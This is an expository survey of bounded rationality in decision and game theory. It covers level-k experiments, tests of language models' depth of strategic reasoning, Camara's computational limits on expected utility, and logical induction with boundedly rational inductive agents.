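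Lipman asks whether the agent's list of options ever stops growing. If it does, the list contains every way she could think further and how good each looks to her, so the analyst can assume without contradiction that she takes the option that looks best. Going through all the finite levels isn't always enough, because a procedure may use one computation from every level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction past the finite levels and proves that it eventually stops, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much a single computation can reveal. The analyst carries out this construction, and the agent never has to. Lipman's approach removes the charge of inconsistency, but it predicts little until someone specifies how the options look to the agent, and her impressions may be badly wrong.

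Halpern and Pass limit their model to players with enough experience to know how each machine performs. They add that an analyst can include the effort of searching for a better strategy in the complexity function. A no-regret learner avoids the regress of reasoning about how to reason because she follows a fixed rule, and the theorem guarantees the rule's performance without assuming that she chose it.

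*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) offers a reply that makes predictions. Step k of reasoning has a cost c(k), which depends on the person and the kind of game, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs. The player keeps reasoning until the next step's value is less than its cost. She doesn't look beyond that step, since she can't know what she has not yet thought of. Alaoui and Penta claim that her depth of reasoning varies as if she weighed value against cost, though she does not do so consciously. *Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2013) derives this rule from axioms, one of which is that reasoning has value only because it may improve the player's choice.

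They tested it with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 more, and if they tie, both get 10 more. A player who doesn't think strategically says 20, one step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps lead to 18, and so on. Suppose the first four steps take 1, 4, 9 and 16 units of effort, and each step is worth 5 units of effort to the player. She stops after two steps. She then says 18 if she believes the other player takes at least one step. If a larger bonus raises the value of each step to 10, she takes a third step and can say 17.

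In the experiment, 120 students in Barcelona played with a bonus of 20 tokens and with a bonus of 80. Each token was worth five euro cents, and the students learned no results until the end. Maths and science students, and those who scored well on a reasoning test, chose lower numbers with the larger bonus in all three comparisons, and each difference was significant at the 1% level. Students also tended to choose lower numbers against opponents from the group they thought more sophisticated.

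But higher stakes can also lower the numbers people choose without making them reason any further. Someone who thinks the other player has a 40% chance of saying 20, a 10% chance of saying 19 and a 50% chance of saying 18 does best with 19 when the bonus is 20 and with 17 when it is 80. The result therefore fits the cost-benefit account but doesn't rule out this other explanation. Under either explanation, a level of reasoning estimated at one set of stakes may not carry over to another.

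### How deeply people reason

Rosemarie Nagel ran the best-known experiment on depth of reasoning in 1995. Groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a fraction p of the average won a prize. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses averaged about 37 when p was two-thirds. When p was one-half, they averaged 27. The equilibrium guess is 0 in both cases. Guesses bunched around particular numbers, which were lower when p was lower, as expected if people start near 50 and multiply by p once or twice.

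A single guess can't show how someone reached it. A player who notices that nobody should name more than 66.7, and treats every remaining number as equally likely, predicts an average of 33.3 and names 22.2, the same number as a level-2 player.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed their 2006 experiment to separate such players. They had 88 people play 16 different two-person games without feedback. In each game, both players had their own limits and tried to guess a given multiple of the other's guess. Suppose Rowena must guess between 300 and 500 and aims at 0.7 times Colin's guess, while Colin must guess between 100 and 900 and aims at 1.5 times hers. At level 1, she expects him to guess 500, so she guesses 350. At level 2, she expects him to guess 1.5 × 400 = 600, so she guesses 420. At level 3 she guesses 367.5, and in equilibrium she guesses 500. Over 16 games, each way of reasoning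 produces a different series of guesses.

Of the 88 people, 43 guessed exactly what one type would guess in at least seven games. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played equilibrium. Many of the games allowed hundreds of possible guesses, so this many exact matches are very unlikely to be luck. The other 45 people's guesses were harder to classify, so the experiment supports level-k as a description of many people but not everyone.

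### Is level 0 chosen to fit the data?

Critics object that an analyst who can choose level 0 after seeing the results can explain almost anything. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 33.3 is level 1 if level-0 players guess 50 on average, and level 2 if they guess 75 on average. Alaoui and Penta, who use this kind of model, agree that the game has no obvious level 0 and that the level-1 guess is highly sensitive to which level 0 is chosen.

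One reply is to fix level 0 in advance. Crawford assumes that a level-0 player chooses uniformly at random among the possible decisions and, in games with private information, does so independently of their own value. He also notes that the estimated share of people at level 0 is usually zero or close to zero. Level 0 is a starting point in other players' reasoning, so an analyst can't use it to classify people whose behaviour the model doesn't otherwise explain.

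Researchers can also choose games in which the starting point hardly matters. In the 11–20 game, 19 is the best response both to 20 and to a random number.

These replies work for games about numbers. They are weaker when some options stand out because of their names or positions, because the analyst must then judge what an unreflective player would notice. In 2014, Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden tested whether one specification of level 0 could explain behaviour in several games with the same labelled options, and found that it could not. A level-k prediction for such a game needs evidence about level 0 that is independent of the data it is meant to explain.

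### Language models

The guessing game is awkward for measuring depth of reasoning in language models, because their training text discusses it at length. Some versions are also poor tests of any player's depth of reasoning. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses the formula 50pᵏ to convert guesses into levels of reasoning in two-player contests. When p is below 1, the lower number always wins these contests, so a player can safely choose 0 without thinking about the opponent.

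Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built games in which each level of reasoning, up to a set depth, calls for a different action. In one game, the correct choices starting at level 0 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model that has only learned to subtract three fails at level 4. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on four games, at depths from 1 to 10.

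When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models usually reasoned to the right depth. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating a best response. When they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, by an amount that varied between games. The models can therefore reason far deeper than most people when they know the required depth, but they are much less reliable at inferring it.

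Studies that leave the depth to the model find smaller numbers. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 replication of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games in which models trained to reason took nearly three steps, compared with fewer than two for people. *CHBench* (2025) describes a model's play as a mixture of up to four levels. Teo cites a 2025 comparison in which leading models guessed about 18 where people guessed about 37. In a group of people, the models' deeper guess would lose to a level-2 player's, because two-thirds of 37 is about 25.

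Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round game where players contribute to a common fund, people start by giving about half of what they have and then give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models kept contributing in the last round even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that such models pick a level that suits the type of game and stay there. This evidence comes from one older family of models, but it counts against using a language model as a stand-in for people in games with several rounds, even if its first move looks human.

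### Which model to use

For a game that people will play once, without practice, a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model is the best place to start. The analyst should fix level 0 before looking at the data, estimate players' levels at similar stakes, and check whether the conclusion changes if everyone moves up a level. If people will play many times and see the results, their first guesses matter less and a learning model fits better.

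The no-regret model usually suits software that plays repeatedly, such as a program that bids in thousands of auctions a day. The program's designer can often prove that it has low regret, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how it chooses its actions. The model works best when each program has little influence on what the others do later. When a few programs monitor and punish one another, regret is the wrong measure because it ignores how the others would have responded to different actions. A machine game in which complexity explicitly lowers a player's payoff is then more informative.

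When players can read one another's programs, the analyst also needs a machine game, in which each program takes the other's code as part of its input. Level-k and no-regret models don't represent that information. The analyst has to specify how long a program may spend reading the other's code, since two programs that simulate each other in full may never finish.

No useful theorem covers every bounded agent, because bounded agents include those that always take the first option on the list. A proof meant to apply widely should assume a standard of performance, such as vanishing regret or the BRIA condition, and leave open how the agent meets it. The proof then covers any person, firm or program that meets the standard, but it usually describes only the long run.

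## Expected utility when consequences are hard to work out

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns one agent with no opponents to predict, so it is the simplest place to see the effects of limited reasoning. Suppose someone will draw a ball at random from a bag of sixty balls numbered 1 to 60. Ticket A pays $90 if the number is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Ticket B pays $90 if the number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 24.

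Both tickets pay on the same twenty balls, because a number's square is one more than a multiple of 24 exactly when neither 2 nor 3 divides the number. For example, the squares of 5, 7 and 11 are 25, 49 and 121. Nora, who cares only about average winnings, doesn't know this rule. She values ticket A at $30. For ticket B, she reasons that dividing a square by 24 can leave 24 possible remainders, treats them as equally likely, and values the ticket at $3.75. If someone offers her $10 for either ticket, she keeps A and sells B.

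### Two descriptions of one lottery

In the theorem, tickets A and B are the same object before the proof begins, because both are the lottery "$90 with probability 1/3, nothing with probability 2/3". The proof has four steps.

1. Give $90 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. The utility of $10 is then p, the chance of winning $90 that Nora finds equally good.
2. Replace each outcome in a gamble with the equally good chance of $90. The independence axiom guarantees that this leaves the ranking unchanged.
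3. Multiply out the stages, so that each gamble becomes a single chance of winning $90.
4. Rank the gambles by that chance.

Nora prefers ticket A to $10, which requires p to be below 1/3, but she also prefers $10 to ticket B, which requires p to be above 1/3. No utility function can meet both requirements, because she has ranked the same lottery both above and below $10.

None of the four axioms mentions descriptions. The theorist converts words into probabilities before applying the axioms, and step 3 assumes that the agent treats a gamble with many stages exactly like its multiplied-out form. To save the theorem by calling A and B different lotteries, an analyst would need a probability that ticket B pays, and no consistent description of the draw gives Nora's figure of 1/24.

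### Lipman's impossible worlds

Lipman models beliefs like Nora's by adding "impossible worlds", in which logical truths can fail. He gives three reasons not to add every such world at the start, though that would be simplest. First, an agent betting on the first 10,000 digits of √2 would need at least 100,000 states, and she would have to rank every possible assignment of payoffs to them, which is odd to ask of a bounded reasoner. Second, some states would be bizarre, such as one where 200 times 1 isn't 200. Third, the standard theory would require her to have sensible preferences even after nonsensical news, such as that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

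He therefore works backwards from what the agent prefers after each consistent set of statements she might hear. Suppose Nora holds an unmarked ticket and learns its terms in either wording A or wording B. She would keep the ticket after hearing A but swap it for $10 after hearing B. Ordinary expected utility can't represent this, because information only rules out states in that theory, and both wordings rule out the same ones.

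Lipman calls two sets of statements recognised equivalents if they are logically equivalent and the agent has the same preferences after either. A set I is at least as informative to her as a set J if she recognises I as equivalent to J, or to I and J together. In the second case, J follows from I, and hearing it as well changes nothing for her. His main axioms are:

- **Representability:** after any information that matters to her, some utility function describes her ranking of the options.
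- **Transitivity of information:** if I is at least as informative to her as J, and J as K, then I is at least as informative as K.
- **Piece-by-piece information:** I is at least as informative as J exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in J taken singly.

If there are finitely many genuine states and finitely many different rankings, these axioms and one mild technical condition are enough for a representation. There is a set of worlds S\* that includes all the genuine states, a probability distribution over S\*, a utility function u, and a rule h that fixes what each option f pays in the added worlds. After hearing I, the agent prefers f to g exactly when

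E[u(h(f)) | I is true] > E[u(h(g)) | I is true],

where the averages run over the worlds in S\* in which I holds. For Nora, the added worlds include one where the ball is number 5, wording B correctly describes the ticket, and the ticket pays nothing. If she still thinks the sixty balls equally likely, impossible worlds of this kind must have a total probability of at least 1/3 − 1/24 = 7/24 once she has heard wording B.

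Because the framework is so general, it yields fewer predictions. The set of impossible worlds isn't unique, and the axioms don't restrict what options yield there. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how Nora would value a third wording from how she values wording B. The framework also drops the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom in Savage's theory. Lipman shows that adding worlds can allow even a perfect logician who violates that principle to be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. He concedes that observers may never see enough of an agent's preferences after different pieces of information to test the model conclusively.

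Assumptions about how the agent reasons restore some of the theory's content. Suppose she notices whenever a single statement implies another, but may miss what several statements imply together. Then every impossible world is a combination of genuine worlds. Two genuine worlds can be combined by keeping only what is true in both, which leaves open whatever they disagree about, or by keeping everything that is true in either, which makes contradictory statements true.

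The axioms also exclude agents with a fixed amount of time, who are among those one would most like to model. A student with an hour to spare might be able to derive a lemma from a set of axioms, or a theorem from the lemma, but not the theorem from the axioms. This violates the transitivity of information. The framework suits agents who fail to see certain connections however long they have. Lipman suggests applying it to contracts. A contract that fully insures someone in every genuine state may still look risky to her, and she may prefer a simpler one that insures her less.

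### Simple options, too many combinations

Nora's difficulty came from an awkward description. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) finds that expected utility can be too hard to maximise even when every option is described plainly, because an agent who faces many decisions has too many combinations to compare.

In Camara's model, the agent makes n decisions and picks one lottery from a short list for each. Each lottery specifies a payoff for each range of a single random number, which is the same for all the lotteries. Her utility u(x₁, …, xₙ) depends on all n payoffs. Camara calls her choices rational if they always maximise the expected value of some continuous u, and tractable if a computer program could make them in time that grows no faster than some power of the length of the description of her options. With fifty decisions and two options for each, the description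 lists only 100 lotteries, but she can combine them in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁵.

In his simplest example, the agent can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each of two fruits, she chooses a ticket that delivers it if a coin lands heads or one that delivers it if the same coin lands tails. She is sure to eat if she picks heads for one fruit and tails for the other, but she goes hungry half the time if she picks heads for both. She can't see this difference by looking at one fruit at a time, because every ticket delivers half the time.

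With many fruits and more than two possible events, this hedging problem becomes as hard as MAX 2-SAT, a standard computer science problem. Given a list of clauses such as "a or not b", the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible are true. In Camara's proof, each variable becomes a fruit with a "true" ticket and a "false" ticket, and the random number picks one clause. The "true" ticket for a delivers its fruit if the chosen clause contains "a", and the "false" ticket delivers it if the clause contains "not a". The agent eats exactly when her tickets make the chosen clause true, so her expected utility is the share of clauses that are true.

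If the four clauses are "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", every choice of truth values makes three of them true, so no choice of tickets feeds her more than three times in four. Anyone who could always find the best tickets quickly, even with hundreds of variables, could solve MAX 2-SAT quickly. That would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find.

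Camara extends the argument to every symmetric utility function, meaning one for which it doesn't matter which decision produced which payoff. If P ≠ NP, maximising its expected value is tractable only when the function is a sum of separate terms,

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An agent with such a function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. The theorem implies that an investor who cares only about her total income either is risk neutral or doesn't always maximise expected utility.

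In the experiments of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), narrow bracketing best described 68–78% of subjects, depending on the experiment, while only 6–13% considered their decisions together. But intractability can't be the whole explanation, because people also bracket narrowly when there is almost nothing to compute. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. There were only four possible pairs of choices. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750.

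Utility functions that aren't symmetric allow more flexible shortcuts. Where someone lives affects how much she wants sunscreen and a winter coat, but she can plan both purchases for each possible city and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. He defines its limits using a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions that the utility function doesn't separate. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest fully connected graph that one can make from it by deleting points and merging neighbours. If this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n, a program can maximise expected utility in a reasonable time on menus where each decision leaves the options for the others unchanged. The program may need precomputed advice that depends only on the length of the menu's description.

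### Which complexity assumptions still stand

Camara proved that the logarithmic limit is also necessary for general utility functions, assuming a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This version held that no program can solve a logic problem called 3-SAT in much less than exponential time, even with a moderate amount of precomputed advice. The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes less than exponential time and needs no advice, with a proof formalised in the Lean proof language. OpenAI announced its own refutation in the same month.

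| Camara's result | What it assumes | The assumption in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tractable symmetric utility function is a sum of separate terms | P ≠ NP | Open |
| For any tractable utility function, the Hadwiger number grows at most logarithmically | Exponential Time Hypothesis, with advice allowed | False |
| For any tractable utility function, the Hadwiger number can't keep pace with any fixed power of n | No fast program for 3-SAT, even with advice | Open |
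| No tractable rule that obeys the axioms guarantees a fixed share of the best payoff, for many objectives | No fast program for 3-SAT, even with advice | Open |

The second result now has no proof, though it could still be true. The third rules out utility functions in which large groups of decisions all interact, but does not settle the case of those whose Hadwiger number grows faster than a logarithm and more slowly than any power of n. Camara's proof of the last result uses the second at one step, but the third appears to be enough for that step.

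The new algorithms change nothing for actual shoppers or investors. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But Camara's theorems describe how difficulty grows as menus get longer without limit, so even an unusable algorithm can remove the support for them.

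The same feature limits what the surviving theorems imply about real choices. A program can store the best answer to any particular menu, so tractability restricts only how choices vary across all possible menus. A method that finds the best option in a minute on 99% of menus and picks a worse one on the rest also counts as tractable. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that such a method may be sensible but isn't rational by the von Neumann-Morgenstern definition, which requires the best choice every time. His theorems therefore allow for people who nearly maximise expected utility on the menus they usually meet.

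### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent who can't maximise her true objective can either obey the axioms by maximising some easier utility function, or use a rule of thumb that isn't consistent with maximising any utility function. Camara proves that the rule of thumb can be far better.

Suppose she makes 98 decisions, each between two tickets that may pay $1 depending on a single random draw from the numbers 1 to 100. Each decision's "solo" ticket pays on a different number from 1 to 98, while every "shared" ticket pays on both 99 and 100. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings, so the first dollar is worth more to her than the second. If she takes each decision separately, she always picks the shared ticket because it pays twice as often. This gives her a 2% chance of $98, for an expected utility of 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20. The best combination is one shared ticket and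 97 solo tickets, with an expected utility of 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99. Her separate decisions obey all four axioms but give her about a fifth of the best possible expected utility. With 9,998 decisions and numbers from 1 to 10,000, they would give her about 2% of it.

A "greedy" rule avoids this. The agent takes the decisions in order and chooses whichever ticket adds most to her objective, given what she has already chosen and assuming that later decisions will add nothing. She starts with a shared ticket. A second one would add 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008 and a solo ticket would add 0.01, so she takes solo tickets for the rest and ends with the best combination. Camara proves that this rule achieves at least half the best possible payoff if more is never worse and each addition is worth less the more she already has. For many such objectives, no tractable rule that satisfies the axioms can guarantee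 any fixed share of the best possible payoff as the number of decisions grows.

The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom, since the smallest advantage in an early decision outweighs any advantage in a later one. But the agent can improve on any tractable method that obeys the axioms by running both that method and the greedy rule, calculating what each result is worth to her, and taking the better one. She never does worse than with the original method, and she keeps the greedy rule's guarantee of one half. However, her choice between two given combinations may now depend on which others are available, which no single utility function allows.

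### Which money pumps a trader can run

The traditional defence of the axioms is that people who break them lose money. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original fruit and less money. The argument assumes that a trader can find this profitable sequence of trades, called a money pump, but finding it also takes computation.

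The trader can make a sure profit from Nora. If she owns ticket B, she will trade it and $20 for ticket A, which she thinks is worth $26.25 more. Both tickets pay on the same balls, so she has just lost $20. The trader needs to check only sixty squares to know that his profit is safe. If it were infeasible to show that the two tickets match, he would be gambling too, and he couldn't count on profiting from Nora's inconsistency.

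However, a trader may know the answer to a problem he couldn't solve, because he built the problem from the answer. He can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers, print the product on a ticket, and promise $90 if the smaller prime ends in 3. Nora can't factor the product, but she knows that such a prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so she values the ticket at $22.50. The trader chose a smaller prime ending in 7, so the ticket he sells her for $20 is worthless. This follows logically from the printed number, but Nora can't work it out, so her best protection is to ask who wrote the question.

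Money pumps are much less of a threat to an agent whose only problem is the number of combinations. The best of 10¹⁵ combinations may be impossible to find, but comparing two of them is easy when their payoffs are plainly listed. Suppose she accepts a trade only if it raises the expected value of her objective, calculated over everything she holds, including cash. No series of trades can then return her to her original holdings with less money, because each trade raises that expected value and such a loss would lower it. If she uses the greedy rule on large menus, she may miss gains and her choices there can break the axioms, but she is still safe from pumps.

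People who obey the axioms can still choose a combination that is plainly worse in money. Those who gave up $10 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment could have been maximising a sum of separate utilities, one for each decision, which the axioms permit. Camara cites a proof by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that any narrow bracketer who cares about total income will sometimes make such a choice, unless her attitude to a gamble never depends on how much she already has.

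An agent who faces such offers repeatedly can also learn to refuse them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) prove that agents who keep testing efficient hypotheses avoid sure losses in the long run. If an option guarantees some payoff, these agents learn to earn at least that much. A trader may still profit from the agents' early mistakes.

### The axioms as an ideal to approximate

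A defender of the axioms can accept all this and reply that the axioms describe the choices a person would want to make if she could finish thinking, not the choices she makes with limited time. When Nora learns that her two tickets pay on the same balls, she corrects her valuations rather than defending them as a matter of taste, which suggests that she already accepted the axioms as a standard. Camara's own argument also relies on expected utility, since he scores the greedy rule by the expected value of the agent's objective.

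This reply succeeds for the agent's objective but not for her pattern of choices. One agent can satisfy every axiom and earn a fifth of the maximum available, while another violates an axiom and earns all of it. A bounded agent who tries to make her choices look more consistent may therefore move further from what she wants. Camara recommends judging her by how close she comes to achieving her aims, whether or not an observer could explain her choices with a utility function. Expected utility still measures her success, and the four axioms hold for that measure even when her choices violate them.

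## Agents that learn what they cannot compute

Suppose an agent can either take 0.6 for certain or choose an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit and choosing the π option if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0, but this calculation is far beyond any computer. An agent that can't predict the digit better than a coin toss should presumably take the 0.6. The theory can't justify this choice because it assumes a logically omniscient agent, for whom the probability that the digit is 1 is exactly 0 or 1.

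Oesterheld and colleagues, who use this example, argue that no theory could tell an agent, for every problem, how best to spend ten hours of computing time on it. Their more modest aim is that an agent facing a long series of such choices should learn to make them well, even if it starts out badly.

### A choice that defeats omniscience

More computing power wouldn't always help. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option A pays 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on the same problem, chooses A, and 0 if the program chooses B.

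Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, never randomises, and always takes the option it knows is worth more. It knows what its program will choose. If the program chooses A, B is worth 1 and the agent should take B. If the program chooses B, B is worth 0 and the agent should take A. In both cases the agent must do something other than what it knows it will do, so no such agent can exist.

The offer is artificial, but games have the same features. Each player tries to predict what the other will do and may gain by doing something the other didn't expect.

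### Market prices for mathematical statements

A bounded agent could start by assigning sensible probabilities to statements that it can't yet prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives the statement a probability of 0.7 must buy and sell shares in it at 70 cents.

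Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements, and the reasoner posts new prices. The traders are programs that see all the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficient if its computing time for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged by every assignment of truth values that fits the proofs so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

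A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This requirement is weaker than the traditional one that an agent must never accept a sure loss. A logical inductor can still lose some bets to a trader who knows a logical fact that its prices don't reflect, as Nora did with her ticket on the factors of a large number.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain. The traders' orders must change continuously with the prices, because otherwise such prices might not exist. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would profit whatever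 the price was. If its orders instead change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither. When the reasoner meets a new statement of this kind every day, the prices approach 50 cents.

Under the criterion, prices must eventually reflect any efficiently recognisable pattern, because an efficient trader could otherwise profit from it. The price of each statement converges, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the prover won't reach that theorem for centuries. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust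 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If no efficient method predicts the decimal digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

These guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

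### Beliefs about actions not taken

Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with showing why maximising expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities fails as a way for an agent to make decisions, though it seems natural.

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It uses the market to estimate what it will receive from each choice, then makes the choice with the higher estimate. A trader that holds most of the market's wealth can push the estimate for taking the $10 to zero, using bets that are void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5, so the trader gets its money back and can repeat the bets the next day. Some logical inductors therefore lead the agent to take $5 forever. Their prices still satisfy the logical induction criterion, because no trader can profit from correcting a false claim about an action that the agent never takes.

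The agent could expose the error by occasionally taking an option at random. This can be harmful if some options are disastrous, and it can also mislead the agent. Suppose that the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. If it always takes the $5, it gets about $105 a day. But the market can't predict the random experiments, so each day's bonus is the same whichever amount the agent takes. The agent therefore learns from its experiments that taking the $10 brings $5 more, and it settles on the $10, which earns it about $10 a day.

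### Promises and tests

The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs) doesn't require an agent to have beliefs about actions it doesn't take. In round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assume that the other options would have given any particular reward.

A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward pₜ for taking it. The analyst chooses the class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent must do what it recommends. If M is the set of rounds that count as tests, the record of the hypothesis after T rounds is

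Σ (rₜ − pₜ), summed over the rounds t in M up to T.

An agent is a BRIA for the class if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** as T grows, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds falls to zero or below.
- **Coverage:** for every hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or its record at the times of rejection falls towards minus infinity.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and it can avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis can predict a higher reward. To meet both conditions, the agent must earn about as much as the highest rewards that hypotheses predict and that it would reliably get by following them.

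Oesterheld and colleagues show how biased testing would mislead a simpler agent, one that ignores promises and follows whichever rule has earned the most on average. Suppose each option is a number, which is the reward for choosing it. The agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One rule picks the larger number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is. If the agent tests "pick the larger" only in odd rounds and the other rule only in even rounds, the better rule averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. With promises, "pick the larger" can promise exactly 0.4 or 0.9, depending on the round. It keeps its promise in every test, so a BRIA can't go on rejecting it.

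### The criterion applied to π

Now let the agent make a series of bets on π. In round t, it can take a known amount xₜ or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit. The agent soon becomes unable to compute these digits, so whoever pays out the bets needs much more computing power than it has. Suppose that xₜ alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, and that the agent can't predict the digits better than chance.

The condition against overestimation rules out little at first. The agent could bet on π every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, because these average 0.5, which is what it earns.

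Next, add a hypothesis that always recommends xₜ and promises xₜ. The reward from following it always equals its promise, so its record is 0 on any set of tests. By the coverage condition, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so from some round on, the agent's estimate is at least xₜ. The agent might still take xₜ every time and average only 0.45.

The last hypotheses to add always recommend the bet on π and promise slightly less than 0.5, such as 0.49. If the agent tests the 0.49 hypothesis infinitely often, it earns 0.5 per test on average, so the hypothesis's record rises without limit. The agent must therefore eventually stop rejecting this hypothesis as well. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to it, in every round.

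Together, these hypotheses raise the agent's estimate to 0.6 in half of the rounds and 0.5 in the other half. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its reward must average at least 0.55. This requires that, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it take the 0.6 when available and bet on π when the alternative is 0.3.

The criterion also resolves the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5 always keeps its promise, so the agent must average at least 0.5. Option B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take A almost always, without needing to determine what B would have paid. A no-regret learner would have to randomise, because its standard counts every choice of A as a missed payoff of 1.

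### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round it bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose the sure payoff is 0.3 and two hypotheses recommend the bet on π, one promising 0.9 and the other 0.49. The one promising 0.9 wins at first, but loses 0.4 per round on average and soon can't afford to bid. The other then wins and gains 0.01 per round on average. If the sure payoff is 0.6 instead, the hypothesis that recommends it bids 0.6, wins, and gets its money back.

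A good hypothesis might run out of money through bad luck, so the agent also pays every hypothesis an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, while the total paid to all hypotheses in a round must shrink to zero. For example, the agent can pay the ith hypothesis 1/(i²n) in round n.

The auction meets both conditions. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so no account can become negative, and the bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total of all allowances. Under this schedule, that total is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 per round on average. For coverage, a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid and still loses must have too little money to bid what it promises. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount of allowance in its tests, and its record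 falls without limit.

### What BRIAs are certain to learn

The theorem on guaranteed payoffs applies when, in each round, the agent can efficiently compute a number Lₜ and efficiently identify an option that pays at least Lₜ. If the class of hypotheses contains all efficient ones, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Its record never falls below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

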